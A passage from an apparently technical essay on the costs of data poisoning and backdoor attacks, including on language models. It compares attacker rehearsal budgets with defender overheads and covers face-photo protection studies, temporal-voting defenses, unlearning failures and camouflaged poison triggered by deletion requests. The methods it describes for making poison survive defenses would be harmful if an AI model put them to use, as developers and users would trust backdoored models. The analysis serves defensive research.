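An attack can also get cheaper without anyone improving it, because the price of computation falls. Suppose breaking a defense costs ten times what a particular attacker can spend. If the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a fraction $g$ each year, and the attacker's budget stays the same, the attack becomes affordable after

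$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years.}$$

Better attack methods shorten this further. If the number of runs an attack needs also halves every year, the denominator becomes $\ln(1+g) + \ln 2$. The rates in the table are assumptions chosen to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Growth in computation per dollar | Years until affordable, same attack | Years until affordable, runs needed halve yearly |
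|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 8.8 | 2.4 |
| Doubling every two years | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 | 1.7 |

This calculation applies to a training run of fixed size, such as a routine finetune that a company repeats every few months, but not when a developer's models keep growing. Epoch AI found that frontier training costs have grown 2.4-fold a year, even after accounting for falling prices, so an attack that needs a constant number of full-size rehearsals on each new frontier model would get more expensive every year.

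Attack methods don't improve at a steady rate, either. If someone matched the twelvefold saving that Muhamed and colleagues got from small runs, but against a defended model, a tenfold advantage would disappear as soon as they published the method.

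## What changes when the attacker must act before training begins

Someone who attacks a finished model can study it before designing the attack. A poisoner usually has to release the poison before training starts, while the victim can still change the training method. An attacker who gets only one release can't revise the poison afterwards.

In machine learning security, it matters a lot who moves first. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared the two orders for attacks that alter a model's inputs. If the attacker goes first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender goes first, the attacker can adapt, which Goodfellow considers the main reason the problem remains unsolved. Text CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out bots, are an example of the attacker going first. Here the website is the attacker, since it distorts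 the inputs, and once it commits to its distortions, anyone can train a program to read them.

But moving second only helps someone who can see what the other side did. Suppose an attacker has two poisons, the victim has two training methods, and the attack success rates are as follows (all invented):

| | Training method 1 | Training method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison A | 80% | 10% |
| Poison B | 10% | 80% |

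An attacker who knows the victim's method picks the poison that suits it and succeeds 80% of the time. If the attacker has to commit first and the victim can tell which poison is in the data, the rate drops to 10%. If the victim can't tell, the best it can do is choose a method at random, which gives the attacker 45% on average. In general, with $S(P, d)$ as the success rate of poison $P$ against training method $d$,

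$$\max_P \min_d S(P,d) \;\le\; \min_d \max_P S(P,d).$$

The left side of the inequality describes a victim who responds to the poison, and the right side describes an attacker who responds to the training method. The inequality favors the victim, but the victim gets the left-hand side only if they can find out which method works.

### Photos that have to fool every future model

The best evidence that moving first can ruin a poisoning attack comes from *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), which tested two tools, Fawkes and LowKey, that make faint changes to people's photos before they post them. If a company trains a facial recognition system on the altered photos, the system should later fail to recognize the same people in ordinary photos, such as those from a security camera. In this study, the people protecting their photos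 are the attackers and the company is the defender, even though the company is invading their privacy.

The study describes two games. In the one-round game, the user alters some photos and the trainer trains a model on them. The user wins if the changes are small and the model misidentifies the user in an unaltered photo. In the many-round game, the user keeps posting photos, the trainer keeps collecting them, and both the user and the trainer can change their methods between rounds.

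The many-round game is much worse for the user, because the trainer can go back to old photos. Suppose the trainer finds a method in 2025 that defeats the alterations people used in 2021. The trainer can apply it to the 2021 photos and ignore everything posted since. Faces change slowly, so a model trained on photos of someone at 20 can still recognize them at 30. Better alterations in 2026 don't help, because to protect the user, the 2021 alterations would have had to withstand every method invented since.

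Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this on FaceScrub, a collection of more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. They ran each experiment 20 times, with a different celebrity as the protected user each time. They used 70% of that person's photos for training, altered all of them, and tested the model on the remaining 30%. The model matched each test photo to the most similar training photo.

| Protection | Recognition model | Error rate for the protected user |
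|---|---|---|
| None | WebFace | 8% |
| Fawkes (either version) or LowKey | WebFace | 55–77% |
| Fawkes (either version) or LowKey | WebFace, adapted to the tools | No higher than for an average user |
| Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M, the model it was designed to fool | 100% |
| Half Fawkes 0.3, half Fawkes 1.0 | Celeb1M | 6% |
| LowKey | CLIP, finetuned on faces | 16% |

The third row covers a trainer who adapts. Anyone could use the protection tools, so the team ran them on photos of 265 other people and finetuned WebFace to recognize both the original and altered versions. The finetuning took only 500 steps with 32 images each. The team also trained a detector that identified altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so a trainer could discard them if the user had other photos online.

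A trainer who knows nothing about the tools can wait for better recognition models, and the wait can be very short. Fawkes 1.0 came out in April 2021 and failed against MagFace, a model from the month before. LowKey came out in January 2021, the same month as CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. The finetuned CLIP had an error rate of about 8% on ordinary photos. LowKey still had some effect on it but no longer gave much protection.

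The fifth row shows why updating the tool doesn't protect someone who used an older version. Fawkes 1.0 completely fooled the Celeb1M model when it protected all of a user's photos, but the model recognized the user almost perfectly when half of the photos carried the older protection. Even one unprotected photo could greatly weaken the protection.

The team also tested how well attacks on ordinary image classifiers work against newer models. They altered images to fool four models from around 2015, then tried them on later ones. The altered images cut accuracy from 76% to 8% on a model from December 2015, but only from 83% to 57% on one from October 2020. These attacks changed the inputs to models that were already trained, so they are indirect evidence about poisoning. The face experiments also protected only one user at a time and used tidy datasets, though a second collection of celebrity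 photos gave similar results.

Artists who alter their pictures to stop image generators from copying their style have the same problem. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) found that the most successful ways around these protections used only techniques that existed before the protections came out.

### How much of this helps an ordinary victim

The passage of time protects most developers against backdoors less than it protects the face recognition trainer, who has several advantages they lack.

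The trainer can adapt to an attack more easily if the damage is visible. If the system fails to recognize people, the trainer can measure the errors on ordinary photos, try another training method and check whether the errors go down. With a hidden behavior, defenders have "no real way of noticing attacks", as Geiping and colleagues put it, so the trainer doesn't know that a different method is needed, or whether the new one worked. In the invented example, seeing the damage lets the trainer hold the attack to 10% instead of 45%.

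The trainer could also experiment with the attack, because Fawkes and LowKey are public. A criminal group has no reason to publish its poisoning software, so a defender can practice only on attacks from published research, and the group's attack may differ from those.

The two kinds of attacker also need their poison to work for different lengths of time. Someone who alters their photos to avoid facial recognition needs the protection to last as long as their face stays the same. Someone who wants to backdoor a company's next model needs the poison to work in only one training run, and may do all the intended damage before anyone develops a better defense. The company usually can't delay its product for several years to wait for that defense, but it can reprocess its old data with new methods before training the next model, which would stop a backdoor from persisting from one model to the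 next.

A hidden behavior sometimes leaves traces. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, studied poison that makes a language model insert certain content whenever it does a certain task, such as mentioning Guatemala in short verses. Their audit compares the finetuned model with the model it started from. It ranks 141 tasks by how much the predictions have changed, then samples answers on the top three. It reports poisoning if the same new word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the finetuned model's answers on a task and in none of the original's.

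One audit was tested on 108 poisoned versions of Llama. The attack succeeded in 53 of them, meaning that the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task. The audit identified the target task in 45 of those 53 and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. A victim who runs such an audit before releasing a model can remove the suspicious data and train again.

However, the auditor's list has to include the target task. When Sun and colleagues removed it, the audit missed 100 of the 108 poisoned models. One attack also evaded the second stage by rotating among five names for the same thing. A backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase would probably be even harder to find this way, because the auditor's prompts wouldn't contain the phrase.

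A victim also cannot count on a late change of model to disrupt the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that works regardless of which model the victim trains on the data and that survived all 11 data-level defenses they tested.

### Practice instead of feedback

Fawkes users couldn't see the trainer's model, so they had no way to know whether their protection worked. A poisoner can't test the poison on the real victim before releasing it either, but one who knows the victim's training method and has similar data can train substitute models and test the poison on those, as many times as the compute budget allows.

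The imitation has to cover the things that the attacker doesn't know, such as the order of the data. One way is to train $r$ times with each candidate poison, using a different guess each time, and average the results:

$$\bar{S}(P) = \frac{1}{r} \sum_{i=1}^{r} S\big(T_{d,i}(D' \cup P)\big).$$

$D'$ is the attacker's imitation of the victim's clean data, and $T_{d,i}$ is the defended training procedure with the attacker's $i$-th guess at the choices it doesn't know. Testing $c$ candidates with $r$ runs each takes $N = c \times r$ runs.

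This is how having only one chance turns into a larger computing bill. An attacker who could keep trying on the real victim might accept a poison that looked promising in one rehearsal. A one-shot attacker needs to know how reliable it is, and small numbers of runs are poor at measuring that. If the goal is to get one image misclassified, each run gives only a yes or a no. The standard error of the estimated success rate is

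$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}},$$

so for a poison that works 70% of the time, five runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Getting this down to 10 points takes about 20 runs.

Uncertainty about the training method can raise the attacker's costs. At the run length and price assumed earlier, testing 40 candidate poisons five times each takes 200 rehearsals and costs 600,000 dollars. If the victim might use any of four training methods and the attacker tests each candidate five times on each method, the cost rises to 2.4 million dollars. That would deter the commercial rivals in the invented population of attackers, who expected to gain one million dollars.

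The attacker may be able to avoid the extra runs by choosing one of the four methods at random for each rehearsal, which keeps the total at 200. This works if some poison does well under all four methods. If every poison depends on one method, like A and B in the table, more rehearsals don't solve the problem, and the attacker has to accept a lower success rate. That case is better for the defender, because even a state can't solve the problem by buying more compute.

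Results differ on how much a single training choice matters. When Sun and colleagues updated all of a Llama model's parameters instead of a small added set, only 16 of 72 attacks succeeded, all at the higher learning rate. (The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters.) Nobody had tuned those poisons for the lower rate, so an attacker who did trial runs at that rate might have done better.

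*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that poisoning the language model Pythia took roughly the same number of poisoned batches under two learning-rate settings, although the results were noisier at the higher rate. Model size may not be much of an obstacle to the attacker either. *Winter Soldier* (2025) tested three sizes of language model, from 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that poisons prepared on one size also worked on the others.

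### Choices that are secret or do not exist yet

A developer could try to make rehearsal harder for the attacker by keeping parts of the training method secret. Geiping and colleagues note that hiding more from the attacker can only improve their defense. That is true, but a developer who relies on a secret needs some reason to think it will stay secret.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives two conditions for a legitimate secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily if it leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to work it out. Encryption keys and fresh randomness meet both conditions.

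It also matters when the victim draws a random number. If the victim draws it after it finishes collecting data, the attacker can't steal the number before releasing the poison, because it doesn't exist yet. Even an insider who has read every document about the training run can only guess it. The table applies these conditions to some common training choices.

| Training choice | Can the victim replace it easily? | Could a one-shot attacker know it? | Main effect on the attacker |
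|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point and data order | Yes, until training starts | No, if drawn after data collection | More rehearsals per candidate |
| Learning rate, drawn from a range | Yes, until training starts | Only the range, if drawn late | Rehearsals across the range, or a lower success rate |
| Random half of the collected data | Yes, until training starts | Only the proportion, if drawn late | More poisoned examples needed |
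| Model architecture | No, changing it takes a lot of work | Often, from papers or earlier models | Little, if the attacker knows it |
| Type of defense | No, for the same reason | Often, from papers or staff | Little, if the attacker knows it |

The defense in the third row mostly uses up the attacker's poison budget rather than the compute budget. If the victim discards half of the documents at random, an attacker who needs 250 in the final dataset has to plant about 500. The victim also loses half of its clean data, a large sacrifice for doubling the number of documents an attacker has to post.

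Drawing a learning rate at random can also make the model worse, since a developer normally picks the rate that gives the best model. If only a narrow range gives good results, the attacker can prepare the attack using a rate from the middle of that range. The initial weights and the data order are better choices to randomize because most developers don't care which random values they get. But these values protect the developer only if they are drawn after the attacker has acted. Developers often fix the random seed, the number that determines both, so that they can repeat a run exactly. If the seed stays in a configuration file for months, anyone who can read the file can learn it.

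None of these choices is easy to replace after training. If the seed leaks the next day, the one-shot attacker can't use it, but an attacker who can still add data to the next run might, if the victim reuses the seed. A developer who retrains every month should draw new values each time.

Attackers can keep secrets too. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest that a photo protection tool might resist trainers who adapt if it used secret randomness for each user, because learning to undo one user's alterations wouldn't help with another's. Nobody had built such a tool when they wrote, and it wouldn't stop a trainer who waited for better models.

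### When the attacker gets another chance

Many victims don't train just once. A company may collect web pages every month and retrain its spam filter on them, or regularly finetune a chatbot on conversations with users. If each attempt has probability $p$ of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $k = 5$, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. An attacker with twelve monthly chances could match that with a poison that works only about 9% of the time. Repeated chances can therefore replace much of the rehearsal that a one-shot attacker would need, so an estimate of the compute needed for a one-shot attack may be far too high for a victim who retrains often.

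The formula can also be badly wrong, because attempts on the same victim are rarely independent. The table gives the result for five attempts under different assumptions, all with a 20% chance of success on the first attempt.

| Relationship between attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent | 67% |
| All succeed or all fail | 20% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises by 10 points each time | 93% |
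| After each failure, the victim has a 30% chance of finding and permanently blocking the attacker | 43% |

The second row could happen if the 20% reflects the attacker's uncertainty about the victim's filter. A filter that removes a poison in January will probably remove the same poison in February, and a poison that works in one training run may keep working each time the victim retrains. Goodfellow makes a similar point about altered inputs, noting that an attacker who finds one that causes a mistake can send it again and again.

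Poison can also build up if the victim keeps its old data. An attacker who can plant only 60 documents a month will have 300 in the dataset after five months. The first 60 would probably do nothing on their own, but 300 is more than the 250 that were enough in the pretraining experiments.

To learn from failed attempts, the attacker needs feedback, and can get it by trying the trigger on each new model if the victim releases them to the public. The victim then pays for a full-scale test of the attack against the defense. But this is slow. At one training run a month, 200 attempts would take more than 16 years. Ten would take less than a year, so an attacker who had done most of the search on small models could use the victim's releases for the final checks. Each attempt would also leave poisoned examples in the victim's data, where someone could find them.

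Finetuning services are much faster. When Muhamed and colleagues attacked Kimi K2.5 through one, they were both attacker and customer, so they could submit a dataset, test the resulting model and repeat. Their 200 runs would have taken about 33 hours one after another. An attacker planning to poison another customer of the same service could practice on the same model and against any defense the provider applies to every job. The attacker would still have to guess the victim's clean data and settings. The provider might also notice an account that submits hundreds of nearly identical jobs, but it couldn't see rehearsals on private computers.

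### Limiting attacks by time instead of compute

If attackers can keep adding poison, a defense that works only up to a certain number of poisoned examples may not last long. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, propose limiting the attack by time instead. Each training example gets a "birth date", the time when it first became available to collect. They then define two measures:

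$$\text{earliness} = t_{\text{end}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1, \qquad \text{duration} = t_{\text{last}} - t_{\text{first}} + 1.$$

Here $t_{\text{end}}$ is the last period of data collection, and $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the birth dates of the earliest and latest poisoned examples. If a company collects data through December and an attacker posts poison from August to October, the attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three. The attacker may add or remove any number of examples during that time.

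In this model, attackers can't directly set birth dates. They can choose when to post something, or remove an old example and post it again, but they can't make a new post look two years old. That assumption is reasonable for a company that records when its users create data. It is less safe for web pages, because their owners can edit them without changing the displayed date. For those, a developer would do better to record when its own crawler first saw each version.

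Temporal aggregation is a defense that trains a separate classifier on each period's data and lets the most recent ones vote. Suppose the victim trains one classifier on each month's data and uses the latest 24. Poison posted in the last five months can affect only five of them. If 18 classifiers vote for the right answer and six vote for the same wrong answer, the attacker can at worst switch five votes from the right answer to the wrong one, and the right answer still wins 13 to 11. An attack that started six months ago could force a tie.

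More generally, ignoring ties, an attack with an earliness of $\tau$ months can't change the answer if

$$V_{\text{right}} - V_{\text{wrong}} > \tau,$$

where the votes $V$ come only from classifiers trained before the attack began, and the condition holds for every wrong answer. In the example, if all five affected classifiers originally voted for the right answer, the unaffected votes are 13 to 6, a margin of seven, which is more than five. For a limit on duration, the proof uses the same idea but has to consider every possible position of the attack. If each classifier trains on $n$ months of data instead of one, an attack lasting $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau + n - 1$ of them.

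Wang and Feizi tested this by classifying 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published between 2012 and 2017, into 41 categories. Without the defense, a classifier trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Accuracy was only slightly lower with 24 monthly classifiers voting. For a sizable share of the test headlines, they could prove that no attack would change the answer if it had started at most 8 to 11 months earlier, or if it had lasted at most 6 to 9 months. The defense needs little extra training, because the victim trains one new classifier a month and keeps the old ones.

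This guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's compute budget. A state that rehearses its attack a thousand times still gets only five votes if its poison has been online for five months. But a state agency can easily wait longer, and the guarantee no longer holds once the attack has affected more than half of the voting classifiers.

A simpler version of the same idea is to leave out recent data. A developer who trains only on examples at least a year old is safe from any attack that began within the past year, as long as the dates are right. But old data can be a poor guide to the present. In the headline experiments, a classifier trained on the latest month got 59% of world news headlines right, while one trained on the latest twelve months got only 26%. For travel headlines, the twelve-month classifier did better, getting 62% right compared with 52%.

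The voting defense also seems impractical for developers of large language models, since it would need many separately trained models. Wang and Feizi kept theirs small by using one existing language model, RoBERTa, to turn each headline into numbers, and training only a simple classifier on those numbers for each month. If someone had poisoned RoBERTa, the same flaw could have affected all 24 votes.

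## What the defense and retraining cost the defender

Defenses other than voting can also require more computation, reduce accuracy and cause delays. The defender faces these problems on every run, while an attacker needs compute for rehearsals only when preparing an attack.

### Comparing the two bills

Let the cost of one undefended run be the unit, and let $d$ be the defense overhead, so that a defended run costs $1+d$. The attacker needs $N_0$ runs to prepare an attack on an undefended victim and $N$ runs if the defense is on. The defense therefore adds $N(1+d) - N_0$ to the attacker's bill. A victim who makes $R$ defended runs pays an extra $R \times d$. The ratio of the two is

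$$\frac{\text{added attacker cost}}{\text{added defender cost}} = \frac{N(1+d) - N_0}{R \times d}.$$

In the transfer experiment by Geiping and colleagues, the defense lengthened training from 8 minutes to 40, which makes $d$ about 3.94. Suppose $N = 100$ and $N_0 = 1$. For a victim who trains once,

$$\frac{100 \times 4.94 - 1}{1 \times 3.94} \approx 125,$$

so each dollar the defender spends costs the attacker 125. For a victim who trains 20 times, the ratio is only about 6. The 100 rehearsals are an assumption, not a measurement.

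$R$ has to include every defended run, even those that nobody tries to poison. If 20 companies each use the defense once and an attacker targets one of them, the group's ratio is 6, not 125. If a developer leaves the defense on while testing settings, those trial runs also count, in proportion to their size.

Rearranging the formula shows where the advantage comes from:

$$\frac{N}{R} + \frac{N - N_0}{R \times d}.$$

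If the defense makes each run longer but doesn't make the attacker do more runs, then $N = N_0$ and the ratio is $N/R$, regardless of the overhead. Reducing the overhead improves the ratio only if the defense also makes the attacker do more rehearsal runs.

Surrogate runs can eliminate the defender's advantage. If the attacker does 95 of the 100 rehearsals on surrogates that use a fiftieth of the compute, and only five at full size, all 100 take as much compute as 6.9 full runs.

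| Attacker's rehearsals with the defense on | Full-run equivalents | Ratio, $R = 1$ | Ratio, $R = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 full-size runs | 100 | 125 | 6.3 |
| 5 full-size and 95 small runs | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.42 |
| 1 full-size run | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

In the middle row, a victim who trains 20 times spends more than twice as much on the defense as the attacker spends to get around it.

The last row is plausible. Zhang and colleagues designed a targeted attack for victims who use adversarial training. The attacker adversarially trains a single surrogate model on clean data, then optimizes the poison against it without knowing the victim's architecture. To make the victim misclassify an unaltered target image, the attacker has to change the training images by more than the victim's training guards against, but the method doesn't need a long series of trial training runs.

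A high ratio can also mislead. If a defense has an overhead of 1% and forces the attacker to do two runs instead of one, the ratio is 102, but the attacker needs only about one extra run's worth of compute. A ratio below one can be acceptable to a rich company that expects poor attackers. Anyone who quotes the ratio should also give both amounts.

### What different defenses add to a run

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and found that the papers almost never report running time, memory use or how much computation the defenses need. More than 73% of the defenses had been tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, and only about 20% on the much larger ImageNet-1K.

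*SCOUT* (Afane, Satyam and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense with one of the lower published overheads. The defense trains a small temporary classifier on part of the data, then deletes words one at a time from the training texts to measure how much each word pushes the classifier toward a given label. It discards texts with that label that contain the most influential words, and the victim trains on the rest. The whole process took 19% to 32% longer than undefended finetuning, and 24% longer on average.

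That figure is for three compact text classifiers, each with fewer than 100 million parameters. The method also requires the defender to know which label the attacker is targeting. A defender who didn't know would have to check every label, which would take longer. Ordinary pretraining text has no labels to check. Afane and colleagues left the study of attackers who adapt to the defense for future work, so there is no value of $N$ to go with the 24%.

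In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had a language model rewrite every training example before finetuning, using similar harmless examples as a guide. They timed this defense and CROW, an earlier one that changes the finetuning itself, on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. *TimeGuard* (2026) measured a defense for time-series forecasting models, including one built on a seven-billion-parameter language model.

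| Defense | Measured on | Added time before and during training | Attack success rate, undefended → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | Text classifiers under 100 million parameters | 19–32% | 69–100% → 25–44% |
| Rewriting | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 41% | 84% → 45% |
| CROW | Llama, 8 billion parameters | 102% | 84% → 66% |
| TimeGuard | Forecasting model, 7 billion parameters | 43% | Measured differently |
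| Geiping and colleagues, transfer | Small image classifier | 394% | 100% → 10% |

None of these measurements comes from pretraining a large language model, and the percentages could change a lot at that scale. For example, rewriting took about 26% as long as undefended training, but the victim passed over the data five times and the rewriter only once. Pretraining often uses most of its data about once, so a rewriter as large as the victim might add about 130% to training time. A rewriter with a hundredth of the victim's parameters might add about 1%, though nobody has shown that such a small rewriter would remove the poison without spoiling the text.

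Overheads also delay training. On the same hardware, a 24% overhead would extend a 90-day run to about 112 days, and a 394% overhead would extend it to about 445. A developer can avoid the delay by renting more processors, but would still have to do the extra computation. At Grok 4's estimated training cost, those overheads would add about $118 million and $1.9 billion to each run.

Purification defenses clean the training images instead of discarding them. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds each image from a dictionary of 512 learned patterns, which is too coarse to preserve the attacker's faint changes. This is more than 50 times faster than purifiers that refine each image in hundreds of steps, but it doesn't give a value for $d$, which requires a comparison with undefended training. The purifier has 300 million parameters and trains for 100 passes through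 the data, while the classifier it protects has about 11 million parameters.

The timings in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) have a similar problem. On a language model with three billion parameters, its defense took 3.16 seconds per training step, compared with 2.71 to 2.98 seconds for four other defenses. These figures show which defenses are faster, but not how much time each adds to undefended training.

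A defender can sometimes save computation by accepting lower accuracy. In tests by Branch and colleagues, gradient matching succeeded 44% of the time against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. The purifier cut the success rate to zero, while accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. Saving the images as ordinary JPEG files also cut the success rate to zero and took almost no computation, but accuracy fell to 90.0%, 2.8 points lower than with the more computationally demanding purifier. The attackers hadn't adapted to either method.

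A small drop in accuracy can mean a large increase in errors. In the from-scratch test by Geiping and colleagues, accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than four points, but the number of mistakes rose by 46%.

Suppose a developer splits the data into 20 parts, trains one model on each, and combines their answers by vote. Together the models process the same number of examples as a single model would, so $d$ can be close to zero. If the developer trained each model for as long as the original, $d$ would be 19. In either case, each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and every answer takes 20 times as much computation. Branch and colleagues put the accuracy loss from defenses with mathematical guarantees at more than ten points. Wang and Feizi's voting defense lost much less accuracy, but they used it only to train simple classifiers.

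$d$ excludes the overhead of using the model after training. Halloran and Bhatt also timed CLEANGEN, which leaves training alone and checks the model's words as it writes them. With CLEANGEN, answering the test prompts took 29 minutes instead of 18 seconds. For a chatbot with many users, that overhead would soon exceed any of the training overheads in the table.

### Paying for a poison that got through

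When a developer discovers poison after training, the most obvious remedy is to remove the poisoned examples and repeat the full training run. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes that this can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model.

Retraining also fails if the developer hasn't found enough of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) found that when 1% of the training data was manipulated, the effects remained even after 80% of the manipulated data was identified and the model was retrained without it. Language models may well have the same problem. If an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer found 700, the other 300 could still be enough for a simple backdoor.

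Restarting from a checkpoint may not save much compute. If $m$ poisoned documents are scattered at random through the data, the first one appears on average $1/(m+1)$ of the way through training. For 250 documents that is 0.4%, so hardly any of the training happens before the first poisoned document. The developer could restart from a later checkpoint, before the model had seen enough poisoned documents to learn the backdoor, but would need to know how many are enough.

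Repairing the model can take far less computation. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in a different paper also called *Pick Your Poison*, repaired backdoored image classifiers using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet. Their method makes the model's internal representation of images as different as possible from the original while preserving its accuracy on the trusted data. It repaired every backdoor in their survey and reduced accuracy by at most two points.

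Repairing larger models can also be quick. *Lethe* (2025) repaired language models in 20 to 35 minutes, while two finetuning methods took more than 150 minutes. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares repairs of a seven-billion-parameter image-captioning model after an attack with a simple visible trigger.

| Repair method | Trusted examples | Processor time | Attack success rate afterwards |
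|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on clean data | 1,000 | 25 minutes | 98% |
| Fine-Pruning | 1,000 | 29 minutes | 0.6% |
| ANP | 500 | 2 hours 36 minutes | 74% |
| OrthoPurify, the paper's own method | 64 | 46 seconds | 0% |

At two dollars per GPU-hour, the best repair costs about three cents, while one that failed costs about five dollars. But these attackers hadn't prepared for the repair, whereas Wang and colleagues designed triggers to survive finetuning.

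Machine unlearning methods aim to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining from scratch. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested these methods with an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on movie reviews. The conditions were generous, with a complete list of the poisoned examples and 10% of the original training compute, but none of the methods removed the poison completely.

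In one test, 750 poisoned images had lowered the classifier's accuracy to 81.7%. Ten more passes through the clean data raised it to 87.7%, but a new classifier trained from scratch for the same ten passes reached 89.2%. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more steps than the budget allows.

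Later results are more mixed. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) introduced a method for cases where the developer has found only some of the poison. Its average accuracy loss was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tested Potion on a larger image model. With 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, Potion cut the attack success rate from 100% to 2.3% and lowered accuracy by half a point. With 10% poisoned, it left the model with only 18% accuracy. A newer method, CUTS, reduced the attack success rate to about 2% in all six settings but lowered accuracy by 3 to 18 points.

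Since repairs take so little computation, it usually makes sense to try one first. If a repair costs $C_{\text{repair}}$ and works with probability $q$, the expected cost of trying it and retraining only if it fails is

$$C_{\text{repair}} + (1-q)\,C_{\text{retrain}}.$$

Trying a repair before retraining costs less on average than retraining immediately whenever $C_{\text{repair}} < q\,C_{\text{retrain}}$, where $q$ is the probability that the repair works. A repair that costs 1% of a full run is therefore worth trying if it has more than a 1% chance of working. But the formula assumes that the developer can tell whether the repair worked. If nobody has found the backdoor's trigger, the developer can't distinguish a failed repair from a successful one and may release a model that still contains the backdoor.

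### Attacks that run up the defender's bill

An attacker could increase the compute needed for repair by mixing different kinds of poison. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that a method that helps against one kind often fails against another. Further training on clean data undid much of the damage from poison that lowered overall accuracy, but typically failed against poison aimed at one image. Two methods that update only part of the network made the accuracy-lowering attack worse. A developer facing a mixture might have to try several methods, each using up to 10% of the compute of a training run, and one repair could undo another. The team tested each kind of poison separately, so how much more compute a mixture would require is unknown.

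Mixing types of trigger also works against precautions. SCOUT cut the success rate of a rare-word trigger on one review classifier from 100% to 8%, but a trigger based on biblical writing style still worked 67% of the time. A defender who wants protection against both may need a second defense. If two defenses add 24% and 41% overhead and don't interfere with each other, the defender has about 65% overhead on every run, while the attacker may have needed only a few extra poisoned examples.

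Some attackers may want the victim to find the poison. Lukas and Kerschbaum point out that an attacker who plants too much of it gets a robust backdoor but risks detection, after which the victim may retrain or discard the model. That would be a success for an attacker who wants to delay a competitor. Such an attacker needs only enough suspicious data to make the competitor doubt the model, even if the backdoor doesn't work, and may need no rehearsals.

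*Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, 2021) studies a more direct way to force retraining. Privacy laws let people ask a company to delete their data, and some unlearning methods handle each request with a quick approximate update. Each update adds some error, and the company has to retrain when the total gets too large. The attacker submits examples that cause unusually large errors when deleted, then asks the company to delete them.

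On a task of telling handwritten 3s from 8s, the company could normally handle 132 deletions before retraining. With the attacker's examples, it could handle only about eight. Full retraining takes roughly 1,000 times as long as a quick update, so the average cost of a deletion rises about thirteenfold:

$$\frac{1{,}000 + 8.15}{1 + 8.15} \approx 110 \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{1{,}000 + 132}{1 + 132} \approx 8.5.$$

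Preparing the attack took about nine seconds, and it worked nearly as well when the attacker used similar data instead of the company's own. On four datasets, the attack cut the number of deletions between retrainings by 67% to 94%. All of these results came from simple linear models. Some unlearning methods for neural networks run for a fixed number of steps, so an attacker can't slow them down this way, but these methods may leave some of the deleted data's influence in the model.

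Splitting the data into parts helps with deletions, because the developer has to retrain only the models that used the deleted examples. An attacker can defeat this by spreading the poison around. If $m$ examples land at random in $k$ parts, the expected share of parts that need retraining is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^m.$$

With 20 parts, ten examples affect about 40% of them, and 250 examples almost certainly affect all of them.

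Deleting data can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues) describes an attacker who adds poison along with camouflage examples that cancel the poison's effect. The first model behaves normally and passes any test for the backdoor. The attacker then asks the company to delete the camouflage, and the poison takes effect when the company retrains. A company that honors deletion requests therefore has to audit the model again after each retraining, even if it has added no data.

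### When to spend the money on data and access instead

Data provenance means keeping records of where each example came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Its cost depends on the number of sources and the amount of data, not on the size of the model, and a developer can reuse the records across many runs. By contrast, the overhead of a defense recurs with every run and grows with the run's cost.

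An overhead of 24% adds $13 to a $54 finetuning run, or $260 over 20 runs. Few audits of data suppliers would cost so little, so the defense is the better buy if it works. The same overhead would add $4.3 million to an $18 million run, or $86 million over 20 runs, which would pay for a great deal of record keeping.

Provenance records also make the remedies after an attack more effective. When a developer finds one poisoned document, they can use the records to trace what else came from the same account or supplier. Retraining requires finding nearly all of the poison, and this may be the only practical way to do it. Searching the text itself can fail. Draganov and colleagues report that their poison can survive filters built with knowledge of the attack's exact method and target.

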